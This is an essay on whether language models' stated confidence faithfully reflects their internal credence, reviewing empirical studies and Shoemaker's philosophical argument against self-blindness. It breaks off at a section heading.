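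A report can also be calibrated but unfaithful. If a speaker has a credence of 60%, reports 40%, and is right 40% of the time, the report is perfectly calibrated but misstates the credence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of them. To be calibrated, it would have to hedge heavily, which would misrepresent its confidence. Training that improves calibration could therefore make reports less faithful.

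A high ECE for stated confidence is weak evidence about self-knowledge unless the model's credence is also known. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, for example, Gemma 3 4B's token probabilities were so badly calibrated that less than half of the error in its stated confidence could be a failure of self-report. A low ECE is also weak evidence. GPT-4 uniformly stated 100% confidence on school arithmetic, and some of those statements may have been unfaithful.

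### A wrong scale or missing information

An unfaithful report may put real differences in credence on the wrong scale, or it may not reflect those differences at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide figures that help to separate these two failures. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. In a separate pass, they showed each model the question and its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

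They then used another 1,000 questions to correct both signals. For token probabilities they fitted a temperature, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. For stated confidence they used isotonic regression. This replaces each stated level with roughly the success rate at that level, but never gives a higher level a lower number.

| Model | ECE, stated, raw | ECE, stated, corrected | ECE, token, raw | ECE, token, corrected | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
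|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Stated confidence has a lower ECE than token probabilities in three of the four models when both are raw, and in all four when both are corrected. Kumaran and colleagues mostly compare raw stated confidence with corrected token probabilities, an unfair comparison that makes stated confidence look much worse calibrated.

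Kumaran and colleagues take the improvement after correction to show that the poor calibration came from the scale, not from a basic limitation of the signal. They are right about calibration, but the correction would also calibrate a signal that carried no information. If GPT-4o had picked its confidence levels at random, isotonic regression would have replaced every level with about 64%, the model's overall success rate, and the ECE would have been close to zero.

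AUROC is more useful here because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If stated confidence were just the token probability on an inflated scale, the two would have the same AUROC. They differ by about 0.10 to 0.20, so the token probabilities contain some information about which answers are right that the statements lack. Part of this difference could arise because the statements are very coarse, since answers with the same stated confidence count as ties. The two signals are also only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43, so a linear fit on one accounts for 10% to 19% of the variance in the other. The statements still carried some information, because they helped predict when the models would decline to answer.

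Kumaran and colleagues treat the token AUROCs as unaffected by temperature scaling, which is strictly true only with two options. Suppose a model gives two options 55% and 45% on one question, and on another gives 60% to one option and about 13% to each of the other three. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become about 53% and 41%, so the first question now has the higher one. Something like this happened in the data, because the rank correlations with stated confidence range from 0.23 to 0.51 for corrected token probabilities and from 0.17 to 0.47 for raw ones. The AUROC of the raw probabilities may therefore differ somewhat from the one in the table.

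### Saying "95" for "70"

A speaker who always says "95" for a credence of 70% may be blind to that credence or just bad with numbers, depending on what they say for other credences. Here are three speakers, each with credences of 50%, 70% and 90% in three claims.

| Speaker | Report at 50% | Report at 70% | Report at 90% | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0 points |
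| Inflated | 85% | 95% | 99% | 23 points |
| Constant | 95% | 95% | 95% | 25 points |

The inflated speaker isn't self-blind in any interesting sense. A listener who knew how the speaker inflates its credences could recover each one from its reports, so the reports must depend on the credences. The speaker may have learned an odd meaning for the numbers, or it may be boasting. If it also says "95%" for a 70% chance of rain, that would suggest an odd meaning. The constant speaker's reports carry no information about its credences, which is what one would expect from self-blindness, although they could also come from a habit of saying "95%" without checking. The average gap between report and credence barely distinguishes the two speakers, so a test of faithfulness needs to measure how reports change with credence as well as how far they are from it.

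Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for private scales of this kind in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences where it appeared, measured by agreement among sampled answers. A model could use "perhaps" for things it was nearly sure of and still pass, provided it did so consistently.

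The models had something like a crude private scale. Within a dataset, a phrase's average internal confidence predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, even though internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1.

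Most models kept the phrases in roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. A shifting scale isn't necessarily a sign of blindness, since "tall" also means something different for children and for basketball players. The results for nine of the 13 models fit this comparison, because the confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate (an average correlation above 0.5). But a listener who doesn't know how hard the task is for the model can't tell how much confidence a phrase expresses.

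### Measuring faithfulness directly

The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues set the pattern for direct tests. They split a response into the claims it makes, $A_1$ to $A_n$, and score it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\rvert$$

Here dec is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by the response's wording. A second language model estimated this, and its scores agreed well with survey data on how people understand such phrases. Conf is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. If a model writes "I think Obama was born in 1961" and 12 of the 20 samples don't contradict that, conf is 0.6. The formula doesn't take into account whether the claim is correct.

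Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. They gave every level of internal confidence equal weight in the average score, so a model couldn't score well just because it was usually sure. With a plain prompt, the scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57, and none of the models hedged, even when their samples disagreed. The plain prompt is a weak test of self-knowledge because nobody had asked the models how sure they were, and a person who answers "1961" without a hedge hasn't made a false statement about their own mind. Prompts that asked for hedges are more relevant, and they raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but most scores hardly moved.

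The scores are harder to read than they look. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for reports that don't depend on internal confidence, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) repeats this for constant and random reports in general. But the score for a constant report depends on the constant. If every answer has decisiveness $c$ and internal confidence $v$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

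$$1 - \int_0^1 \lvert c - v\rvert\,dv = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

This score is 0.5 for a model that is always fully decisive, but 0.75 for one that hedges every answer to 50%. The second model would have outscored every model in the study, even though its hedging doesn't reflect its internal confidence. A rise from 0.54 to 0.70 could therefore come from more hedging alone. The better evidence is that decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated, even in two of the best-scoring combinations of model and prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025), a larger follow-up, reports a rank correlation alongside the score, which helps distinguish reports that use the wrong scale from reports that lack information about internal confidence.

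Whether a self-report counts as false also depends on which measure stands in for credence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of each reasoning step with three estimates of internal confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, the wording of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its average internal confidence was 0.61 when estimated from how peaked the next-token probabilities were, 0.70 from agreement among samples, and 0.82 from a combination of token probabilities and the network's internal activity. The wording was therefore slightly or much too cautious, depending on the estimate. (The first estimate involves dividing by eight and capping the result at 1, so its level is partly a matter of convention.) The model got only 11% of the final answers right. Confidence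 in a step isn't confidence in the final answer, but the example shows how the same wording can understate a model's internal confidence while overstating its accuracy.

### Does a model predict itself better than its twin?

Even a faithful report may not come from self-knowledge. If a question is easy, a model will give the right answer a high probability and also state high confidence, and an outsider who knew the question was easy could have predicted both. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by testing whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

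Suppose model A's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with A's own probabilities, 0.10 with those of an unrelated model, and 0.20 with those of a twin of A that started training from different random numbers. The difference between 0.20 and 0.10 then comes from similarity between models, not from any special access A has to itself, though it would look like self-access without the comparison to the twin.

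Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including several such twins, on knowledge of language rather than facts. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one of them ungrammatical. The researchers measured a model's preference directly by taking the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. They also prompted the model with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. The second experiment did the same for two possible next words, in text from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct answer, so a model's answers there couldn't match its probabilities just because both were correct.

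The models did well on the grammar questions by both measures, which suggests that they understood the prompts. But in the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. It was not significantly higher than the correlation between the model's prompted preferences and the direct preferences of its twin, its base or tuned counterpart, or another model in the same family. The correlation with unrelated models was 0.03 lower. Once Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's prompted preferences predicted its own direct preferences no better than they predicted another model's in either experiment. This result held among the largest models.

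This is evidence against privileged access to token probabilities, but Song and colleagues point out that a null result can't rule out introspection in other settings, such as larger commercial models. The questions were also about English, not about the model, and a question about which sentence is better English can be answered from the rules of grammar without consulting token probabilities. The experiments show that the models' answers had no special link to their own probabilities, but not that a model would fail if asked directly for the probability it assigns to each sentence.

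### What the input alone can explain

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a further problem for experiments that seem to find introspection. A model may predict a fact about its internal state from the input text rather than from the state itself. They re-examined experiments in which researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Simple classifiers given only the vectors for the input tokens, before any processing by the transformer, did about as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels from internal activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

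In another of these experiments, the prompt contradicted an answer the model had learned in training, and the labels described how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the learned answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own label correctly 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the vectors for the subject of the question and the false answer was right 57% of the time.

Singh and colleagues didn't test stated confidence, but the objection applies to it too. Questions about obscure people tend to be hard and contain rare names. A model that had learned to state lower confidence after rare names would show a correlation between stated confidence and token probability without any access to that probability. A fair test would train a simple predictor to estimate the model's token probabilities from the question alone, then check whether the model's stated confidence predicts them better.

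In the formal version of the objection, Singh and colleagues require that the label share little information with the input and a lot with the hidden states, the network's internal activity. This is impossible in an ordinary run, because the network computes its hidden states from the input, so anything the hidden states determine is also determined by the input. The requirement makes sense if it is about what a predictor with limited computing power can recover from the input. Singh and colleagues also argue that passing such a test wouldn't be enough to show introspection. Every task a model performs uses its hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in their strong sense requires one process to take another as its object, and they think only evidence about the network's internal mechanism could show that this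 happens.

The objection weakens evidence for self-knowledge, but it doesn't affect Song and colleagues' negative result. It also means faithful reports wouldn't rule out self-blindness. A model that lowers its stated confidence because a question looks hard could be relying on outside evidence about itself, as Shoemaker's self-blind creature does.

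## Self-blindness and Shoemaker's argument against it

Shoemaker invented the self-blind creature to argue that no such creature could exist. His argument is about full belief, which means taking something to be true, with no probability attached. If the argument is sound and extends to degrees of belief, nothing rational could be self-blind about its credences, so the mismatch in language models would need a different explanation.

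### What counts as self-blindness

In 1988 Shoemaker described a self-blind creature as one that has the concepts of belief, desire, intention and so on, and can wonder whether it has a particular belief, but can't find out "except in a third-person way" (quoted in Parrott). It has to watch what it does, or study its own brain, as somebody else would. In lectures published in 1994, Shoemaker tied self-blindness to particular kinds of mental state, so a person might be self-blind about beliefs but not about pains. He also required the person to have normal intelligence, rationality and conceptual ability.

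Parrott gives an example of someone learning about their own belief as an observer would. They notice that they check their locks more often than they did anywhere else they have lived, walk quickly through the streets and keep glancing over their shoulder. They conclude that they believe their neighbourhood is unsafe. Most people have probably made a discovery like this once or twice. A self-blind person would have to discover every belief this way, including the belief that it's raining while they stand in the rain.

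An animal that feels pain but has no beliefs about it isn't self-blind if it lacks the concept of pain. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) asks why Shoemaker is entitled to leave such animals out, since they seem to show that pain can exist without anyone knowing about it. It considers the reply that he needs only some necessary connection between mental states and knowledge of them, but objects that anyone can produce a necessary connection by restricting the cases they look at. It suggests that the better reply is that a necessary connection needs an explanation. One natural explanation would be that pain is by its nature something that creatures with the right concepts know about, and that would be enough for Shoemaker.

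Self-deceived people have the concept of belief and ordinary access to most of their beliefs, but they are wrong about whether they hold particular ones. Shoemaker never denied that self-deception happens. In *First-person access* (Shoemaker, 1996), he finds it hard to see how anyone could have thought that a mind is conscious of everything in it, a view that Freud and later psychologists are widely thought to have refuted. A soldier, for example, may not notice the pain of a wound until the battle is over. Parrott adds that everybody lacks first-person access to some of their beliefs some of the time. Self-blindness, by contrast, is a complete lack of such access to a kind of state.

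A self-blind person also differs from a liar, who knows what they believe and says something else. The self-blind person can be sincere, and their reports may even be correct if they have observed themselves carefully enough.

### Inner-sense and constitutive theories

Shoemaker wanted to refute the inner-sense theory, which holds that people detect their own mental states by a causal mechanism, somewhat as they detect trees by sight. He opens *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II* (1996) with two views that he says he does not hold. The first, which he calls Cartesian, is the opposite extreme from the inner-sense theory. On this view, a mind is transparent to itself, and its judgments about itself are usually taken to be infallible. On the second view, mental states are as independent of our introspective knowledge of them as physical objects are of our perceiving them.

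Shoemaker calls the second view the broad perceptual model, and it has two conditions. The causal condition is that our mental states cause our beliefs about them. The independence condition is that these states could exist even if nobody knew about them by introspection or had the means to. *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, a reply to Shoemaker, explains that he attacks the independence condition.

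Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, explain why inner sense seems to make self-blindness possible. Blind people are as rational and intelligent as anyone else, and they have the concepts of visible things. They just lack one mechanism for detecting them. If self-knowledge also came from a detecting mechanism, the mechanism could be missing in someone whose reason was intact. This gives Shoemaker a short argument:

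1. If the inner-sense theory is true, self-blindness is possible.
2. Self-blindness is not possible.
3. Therefore the inner-sense theory is false.

Shoemaker instead favours a constitutive theory, on which being in a mental state and believing oneself to be in it are not wholly separate facts. In Matthew Boyle's version, which Parrott cites, believing that it's raining and believing that one believes it are a single condition described in two ways. In Shoemaker's, the belief about rain is part of the belief about oneself. According to Shoemaker's *On knowing one's own mind* (1996, first published in 1988), critics of Descartes usually accept that people have some special access to their own minds but deny that this access helps to make something a mental state. Shoemaker defends a qualified version of the claim that it does.

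### The argument about George

Shoemaker uses a puzzle noticed by G. E. Moore to argue that self-blindness is impossible. *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge* (1996) quotes an example from Max Black, "Oysters are edible, but I don't believe that they are". It is absurd for a speaker to assert this, even though the sentence doesn't contradict itself. Oysters can be edible without the speaker believing it, and anyone else could say so without sounding odd. A natural explanation is that sincerely saying that oysters are edible expresses the belief that they are, which the speaker then denies having.

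One might expect a self-blind man to say such things often. He would see the rain, find no sign in his own behaviour that he believed it was raining, and report both facts. Shoemaker argues that a rational man wouldn't. He calls the man George, and Byrne and Paul's reconstruction of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that George is as rational as a normal person and understands the concept of belief, but is self-blind about his beliefs.
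2. He will see that there is something wrong with "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", and because he is rational, he will avoid saying it.
3. He will also see that he should answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?"
4. If he goes on reasoning like this, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
5. If George could be self-blind all the same, we couldn't be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition.
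6. It is better to conclude that George isn't self-blind after all, and that self-blindness about belief is impossible.

The argument relies mainly on how George answers questions about his beliefs. To believe something is to take it to be true, and anyone who has the concept of belief understands this. When someone asks George whether he believes that it's raining, he can look out of the window, see rain and say yes. Philosophers call this transparency, because he answers a question about his mind by answering one about the world. He can also learn the other uses of "I believe", such as hedging, by understanding what the phrase is for. In Parrott's example, a person who has lost their keys says "I believe the keys are in my office" to make a guarded guess.

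The last two steps depend on Shoemaker's further assumption that if self-blindness were a real condition, something ought to count as good evidence that a person had it. This assumption can look like behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just a matter of behaving in certain ways. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout, quotes him as "tempted to say" that if everything is as if a creature knows its own beliefs, then it does know them. The handout questions this inference because people confabulate (sincerely give invented accounts of themselves) and listeners usually accept what others say about their own minds.

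Parrott defends Shoemaker against the charge. George might lie about his beliefs, or not care whether anyone knows them, so his behaviour doesn't always reveal what he knows. But his rationality takes him from what he holds true to appropriate actions, and in many situations the appropriate action is to ascribe a belief to himself. He does this when he has the belief, without first observing himself, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he can learn about his beliefs only from the outside.

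### Conflicting evidence

Shoemaker considered a case in which George might reveal that he is self-blind. Suppose that all George's evidence about the weather points to rain, while all the outside evidence about George suggests that he doesn't believe it's raining. He knows that he shouldn't say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", but his evidence seems to support saying it. He would therefore be puzzled in a way that someone with ordinary self-knowledge wouldn't be.

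Shoemaker replied that the case is impossible, because the outside evidence about what George believes includes the fact that his evidence about the weather points to rain. Once George counts that fact, the outside evidence can't clearly show that he doesn't believe it will rain.

Byrne and Paul think that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. In their example, a self-blind person has seen the cat come in wet and has heard a forecast of rain, but is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would spoil. Anyone who saw another person do this would conclude that the person didn't believe it was raining. Shoemaker wants the self-blind person to also take into account that they have evidence of rain. But having that evidence involves at least believing that the cat came in wet. The person can therefore take it into account only if they already know one of their own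 beliefs, and Shoemaker can't just assume that a self-blind person does.

The objection defeats Shoemaker's reply, but George has another option. If he answers questions about his beliefs by looking at the weather, he will say that he believes it's raining, whatever his missing umbrella suggests. He needs only a reason to trust this method over the evidence of his behaviour, and Byrne's later work supplies one. According to *transparency and self knowledge*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne holds that people learn what they believe by reasoning from "p" to "I believe that p".

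This looks terrible as an ordinary inference, since rain is no evidence that any particular person believes it's raining. But someone following the rule must first recognize that it's raining, and anyone who recognizes this also believes it. The conclusion is therefore true whenever someone follows the rule, so Byrne calls the rule self-verifying. George is clever enough to work this out, and he could then dismiss the evidence of the umbrella by supposing that he had forgotten it.

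### Does George know his beliefs by introspection?

Byrne and Paul ask why George's answers, even if they are always right, would show that he has self-knowledge. Shoemaker may only have described a good way to fake it.

Another reply accepts that George has self-knowledge but denies that this helps Shoemaker. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness, which is only one of several ways to know one's own mental states. The definition of self-blindness rules out introspective awareness but explicitly allows a person to learn about their beliefs from other evidence. George could therefore know all of his beliefs and still be self-blind. Kind argues that Shoemaker overlooks some of the third-person evidence available to self-blind people, and that this evidence can explain why they would avoid Moore's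 sentences.

Kind is right about the definition, but it isn't obvious whether George's method is first-person or third-person. He looks out of the window rather than observing his own behaviour. Other people can't use the method on him either, because a neighbour who looks out of the same window learns only that it's raining. The MIT handout objects that George relies only on evidence that anyone could have. Anyone can see the rain, but only George can use it to find out what he believes.

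If this method counts as first-person access, George isn't self-blind and Shoemaker's second premise stands. But the inner-sense theorist can then reject the first premise, because a person who lost their inner sense could still use transparency and so wouldn't be self-blind. George's reasoning also works if his belief about rain and his belief about himself are separate states. If the method doesn't count as first-person access, George is self-blind and nobody can tell, which is strange but not contradictory.

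Byrne and Paul make a related point with colour vision. People with red-green colour blindness use words such as "red" and "green" much as others do, by relying on different cues. They do this so well that they usually don't realize they are colour-blind until they take a special test, and colour blindness was discovered only in 1798. Even if they could pass every test, this wouldn't show that ordinary red-green vision doesn't exist. Similarly, George's success might show only that rational people have a backup for their inner sense.

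### What would explain the impossibility

Parrott finds it hard to imagine a person as rational as an ordinary adult who lacks first-person access altogether, and he grants Shoemaker's point that there couldn't be one. He still rejects the constitutive theory, and he disputes the claim that self-blindness would be possible if beliefs were wholly distinct from people's beliefs about them.

Shoemaker argued for that claim by analogy. Trees and mountains don't depend on our ways of perceiving them, so they could exist in a world where nothing could perceive them. Parrott replies that a belief, unlike a tree, is always a property of something else, namely a believer. Two properties may be independent in general, but if one is essential to a certain kind of thing, nothing of that kind can have the other without it.

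The Notre Dame guide shows how this can happen. It is a necessary truth that a human being who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. The necessity comes from the restriction to short-lived people, not from the nature of being human, since people might have lived for 200 years on average. Shoemaker's thesis is similarly restricted to creatures with normal rationality and the concept of belief. Perhaps first-person access comes from rationality, or from having the concept, rather than from the nature of belief.

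Parrott develops the version about rationality. The person who keeps checking their locks has good evidence that they believe the neighbourhood is unsafe, but their checking is not evidence that it is unsafe. If they learned about all their beliefs this way, each belief would seem like a fact about themselves that might persist whatever they thought of the reasons for it. But a rational person who decides there is no good reason for a belief normally drops it at once, without having to work on themselves. Parrott argues that nobody could do this if they always viewed their beliefs from the outside.

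Parrott also distinguishes between having a belief and having it rationally. Suppose that the neighbourhood really was dangerous but became safe over several years. The resident now says that it's safe, but keeps fitting extra locks and looking over their shoulder. Parrott thinks that they may still believe it's unsafe, although the belief has become irrational. In his view, the rationality of a belief depends on the person's readiness to judge that it's true, but its existence doesn't. If so, a less rational creature could have beliefs to which it had no first-person access. Such a creature wouldn't refute Shoemaker, because it wouldn't be rational enough to meet his definition of self-blindness, but it would be blind to its beliefs in every other respect.

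The MIT handout suggests a similar reply for defenders of inner sense. They can accept that a person who loses self-knowledge also becomes less rational, and that nobody can have beliefs while being completely irrational. Kidneys can fail even though nobody can be in perfect health without working ones. Likewise, a person's inner sense could fail completely, but that person would then stop being rational and so wouldn't count as self-blind. Partial failures would still be possible, and inner sense could be a causal mechanism, as eyesight is.

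*Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) criticizes Shoemaker's next step, from a necessary connection to a constitutive one. Shoemaker wrote that having a second-order belief (a belief about one's own belief) is "nothing over and above" having the first-order belief together with enough rationality, intelligence and conceptual capacity.

Cox compares this with desire. If Jane wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise will keep her healthy, and is fully rational, she must also want to exercise. Cox argues that it doesn't follow that her wish to exercise simply consists in her other attitudes and her rationality, because a necessary connection can have other explanations. He argues that the inference about second-order belief fails for much the same reasons. He thinks a different argument better supports a suitably qualified constitutive theory, though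 he reports that philosophers widely reject the constitutive theory of beliefs about one's own mind.

### Whether rationality requires self-knowledge

Parrott and the defenders of inner sense both allow that rationality and self-knowledge go together. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore’s Paradox*, asks whether rationality requires self-knowledge at all, in the way that it may require consistent beliefs. He considers several possible requirements, from the most demanding to the least:

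| Requirement | If you believe p, rationality requires that you… |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | know that you believe p |
| Higher-order belief | believe that you believe p |
| No higher-order errors | do not believe that you don't believe p |

Even the weakest of these requirements would make belief about oneself unusual. A perfectly rational person whose senses are systematically deceived can be wrong about almost anything in their surroundings, but if the last requirement holds, no rational person can be wrong in that way about whether they have a belief.

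Barnett opposes all three requirements, but he rejects two common objections. The first is that the self-knowledge requirement leads to a regress. Anyone who believes p must know that they believe it, must therefore also know that they believe that they believe it, and so on without end. The second is that self-knowledge can give way to contrary evidence. If many psychologists told a woman that she didn't really believe her mother loved her, she might reasonably begin to doubt that she believed it. Barnett replies that similar problems arise for logic, since every proposition has infinitely many consequences and many logicians could deny a valid inference, yet few people would conclude that rationality has nothing to do with logic.

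Barnett criticizes the attempt to support these requirements with Moore's paradox. He grants that it's normally irrational to assert "p, but I don't believe that p", leaving aside cases such as a speaker who has a gun to their head. But philosophers have explained this irrationality in many different ways, and Barnett argues that none of the arguments he considers from the paradox to a self-knowledge requirement succeeds. On Moore's own account, for example, asserting something implies that you believe it, so a speaker who adds "but I don't believe it" takes back what they have just implied. George could avoid the sentence because he understood how assertion works, without knowing anything about his own beliefs.

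If Barnett is right, the absurdity of Moore's sentences gives Shoemaker's argument much less support than he takes it to. Self-blindness could still be impossible, because a rational person might always be able to find out what they believe, even if failing to do so wouldn't make them irrational. Barnett's conclusion doesn't directly threaten Parrott's argument, which is about how beliefs respond to reasons and doesn't rely on Moore's paradox.

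Shoemaker also had an argument that doesn't use the paradox. Rational people revise their beliefs to remove inconsistencies, and he held that they need to know what they believe to do this rationally. The MIT handout gives an obvious objection, that the revision could happen automatically and without awareness. Its reply is that people sometimes take deliberate steps to resolve an inconsistency, such as running a further experiment, and these steps make sense only if they have beliefs about their beliefs.

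The reply doesn't seem to cover every case. Suppose a traveller's ticket gives the departure time as 9:00 and the station's website gives it as 9:30. The traveller has good reason to check with the station because the two times differ, and can see this without thinking about their own beliefs.

### Shoemaker's later account

Shoemaker described the constitutive relation more carefully in a 2009 paper and a 2012 chapter, both titled *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief*. He was concerned with standing beliefs, which people keep when they aren't thinking about them, as someone busy cooking still believes that Paris is in France. As the MIT handout summarizes the view, a person who believes p tends to reason and act on the assumption that p whenever it is relevant, although self-deception, for example, can block this tendency. If the person is rational and has the concept of belief, they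 thereby also have a standing belief that they believe p, without having to scan their mind or infer anything. The first-order belief is part of the second-order belief, so the second-order belief can't outlast it.

On this account, people can wrongly think that they don't believe something, but they can't wrongly think that they do, because the belief that they believe it contains the belief itself and can't exist without it. Shoemaker explains apparent counterexamples as cases of contradictory beliefs. On his view, if the resident with the locks believes that they believe the neighbourhood is safe, then they do believe it's safe. They also believe that it isn't, and they are wrong only about which belief is dominant.

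Shoemaker's claim that a standing belief comes with a belief about it covers only "available" beliefs, which a person is ready to assent to, use as premises in reasoning and be guided by in action. This restriction lets him allow for unconscious beliefs, but it also weakens his claim. If a state guides what a person does but they aren't ready to assent to its content, it isn't available, and the theory gives no reason to expect that they will know about it. A critic might call that state a belief to which the person is blind. Shoemaker's account allows it to be a belief, but his claim doesn't cover it.

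### Limits of the argument

The argument is about subjects who reason well, but it isn't entirely clear how well they have to reason. Shoemaker assumes only that George is as rational as a normal person, but George has to apply his method reliably. If he were tired or in a hurry, he might briefly answer from the evidence of his behaviour, which could reveal that he is self-blind.

Barnett describes self-blindness in stronger terms, as a lack of introspective access in someone whose rationality is idealized. An argument about such people may not apply to anyone else. In *Book Symposium* (2021), a critic makes this point against the philosopher Declan Smithies, who holds that ideally rational beings are never mistaken about their own beliefs. The critic replies that people can sometimes, and perhaps always, know their own minds only by inference from evidence, and that beings like those Smithies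 describes are never in that position.

The argument also works less well for other mental states. The MIT handout asks whether George could rely on sentences like Moore's to hide his blindness to his desires and intentions. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds wrong, but people often say, without sounding absurd, that the best thing they could do is go for a run and that they don't want to.

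Shoemaker argues differently about perceptual experience. He imagines a woman who makes normal judgments about the things around her but has no introspective access to how they look to her. The Notre Dame guide illustrates the case with a white wall under red light. If she knows about the light, she can work out that the wall looks red. If she doesn't, she can't say how the wall looks, although anyone else could. Shoemaker accepts that this condition is possible and would be noticeable. He concludes that the woman doesn't have perceptual experiences in the sense that other people do, and so she isn't self-blind either.

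Together, the two cases make it hard to see what could count as self-blindness. George shows no sign of it, and Shoemaker concludes that George has self-knowledge. The woman does show signs of it, and Shoemaker concludes that she lacks the experiences. Both conclusions may be right, but anyone who applies the argument to a new case has to say which of these two it resembles. If a state seems to guide behaviour but never appears in reports, a follower of Shoemaker can always deny that it is the relevant kind of mental state.

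George's method also depends on a feature of full belief. "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it's raining?" are both yes-or-no questions, so he can use his answer to the first as his answer to the second. A person who is 70% sure that it's raining can't answer "How sure are you?" by saying whether it's raining.

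## Can one be blind to a degree of belief?

George, the supposedly self-blind man in Shoemaker's argument, answers "Do you believe that it's raining?" by looking out of the window. To answer "How sure are you?" in the same way, he needs a question about the world whose answer always matches his confidence, and such a question is hard to find. Blindness to credence is therefore easier to imagine than blindness to belief, though how much easier depends on what a credence is.

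### Working out one's credences from behaviour

Philosophers have written a great deal about how people know what they believe and very little about how they know their degrees of belief. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, starts by observing that outside a casino, hardly anyone can honestly put an exact number on their confidence. But most people can say that they have a very high degree of belief in one claim, a fairly low one in another, and a roughly fifty-fifty one in a third.

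In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, rejected the idea that people simply feel how sure they are. He thought that the strength of a feeling would be hard to measure and, more importantly, that people often feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. Few people, for example, feel any conviction that the floor will hold them. Dogramaci agrees, but replies that people may be able to introspect a credence without detecting a feeling.

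Ramsey held instead that a degree of belief is a disposition to act. David Lewis later developed a functionalist account, on which a person's credences depend on causal relations between the person and their surroundings, including how they behave. He thought people implicitly grasp these relations and use them to work out anyone's credences, including their own. If this were the only way people knew their own credences, they would know them only as an observer could, and self-blindness about credence would be normal for humans. But Lewis could be right about what credences are even if people can also introspect them.

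It is also hard to settle, on this account, which credences a person has. Its defenders usually rely on a representation theorem, which proves that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, only one set of credences and utilities fits them. Suppose a woman would pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The natural reading is that she is 70% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain. But someone who was 35% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain would make the same choice if a dollar were worth twice as much to her in the rain. The theorem excludes this reading by assuming that her credences obey the laws of probability, so they add up to 100%, and that the weather doesn't change what money is worth to her. Critics ask why we should think a real person's credences obey those laws.

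Lewis himself distrusted the theorems. He proposed to assign people the credences and utilities that make sense of their behaviour and are rational given their sensory evidence. Dogramaci objects that this won't satisfy the critics, since a person whose choices fit an ideal set of credences may still not have them. If Dogramaci is right, George has a harder task with credences than with beliefs, because he might not be able to work out how confident he is even from a complete record of his own choices.

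### Four theories of introspection

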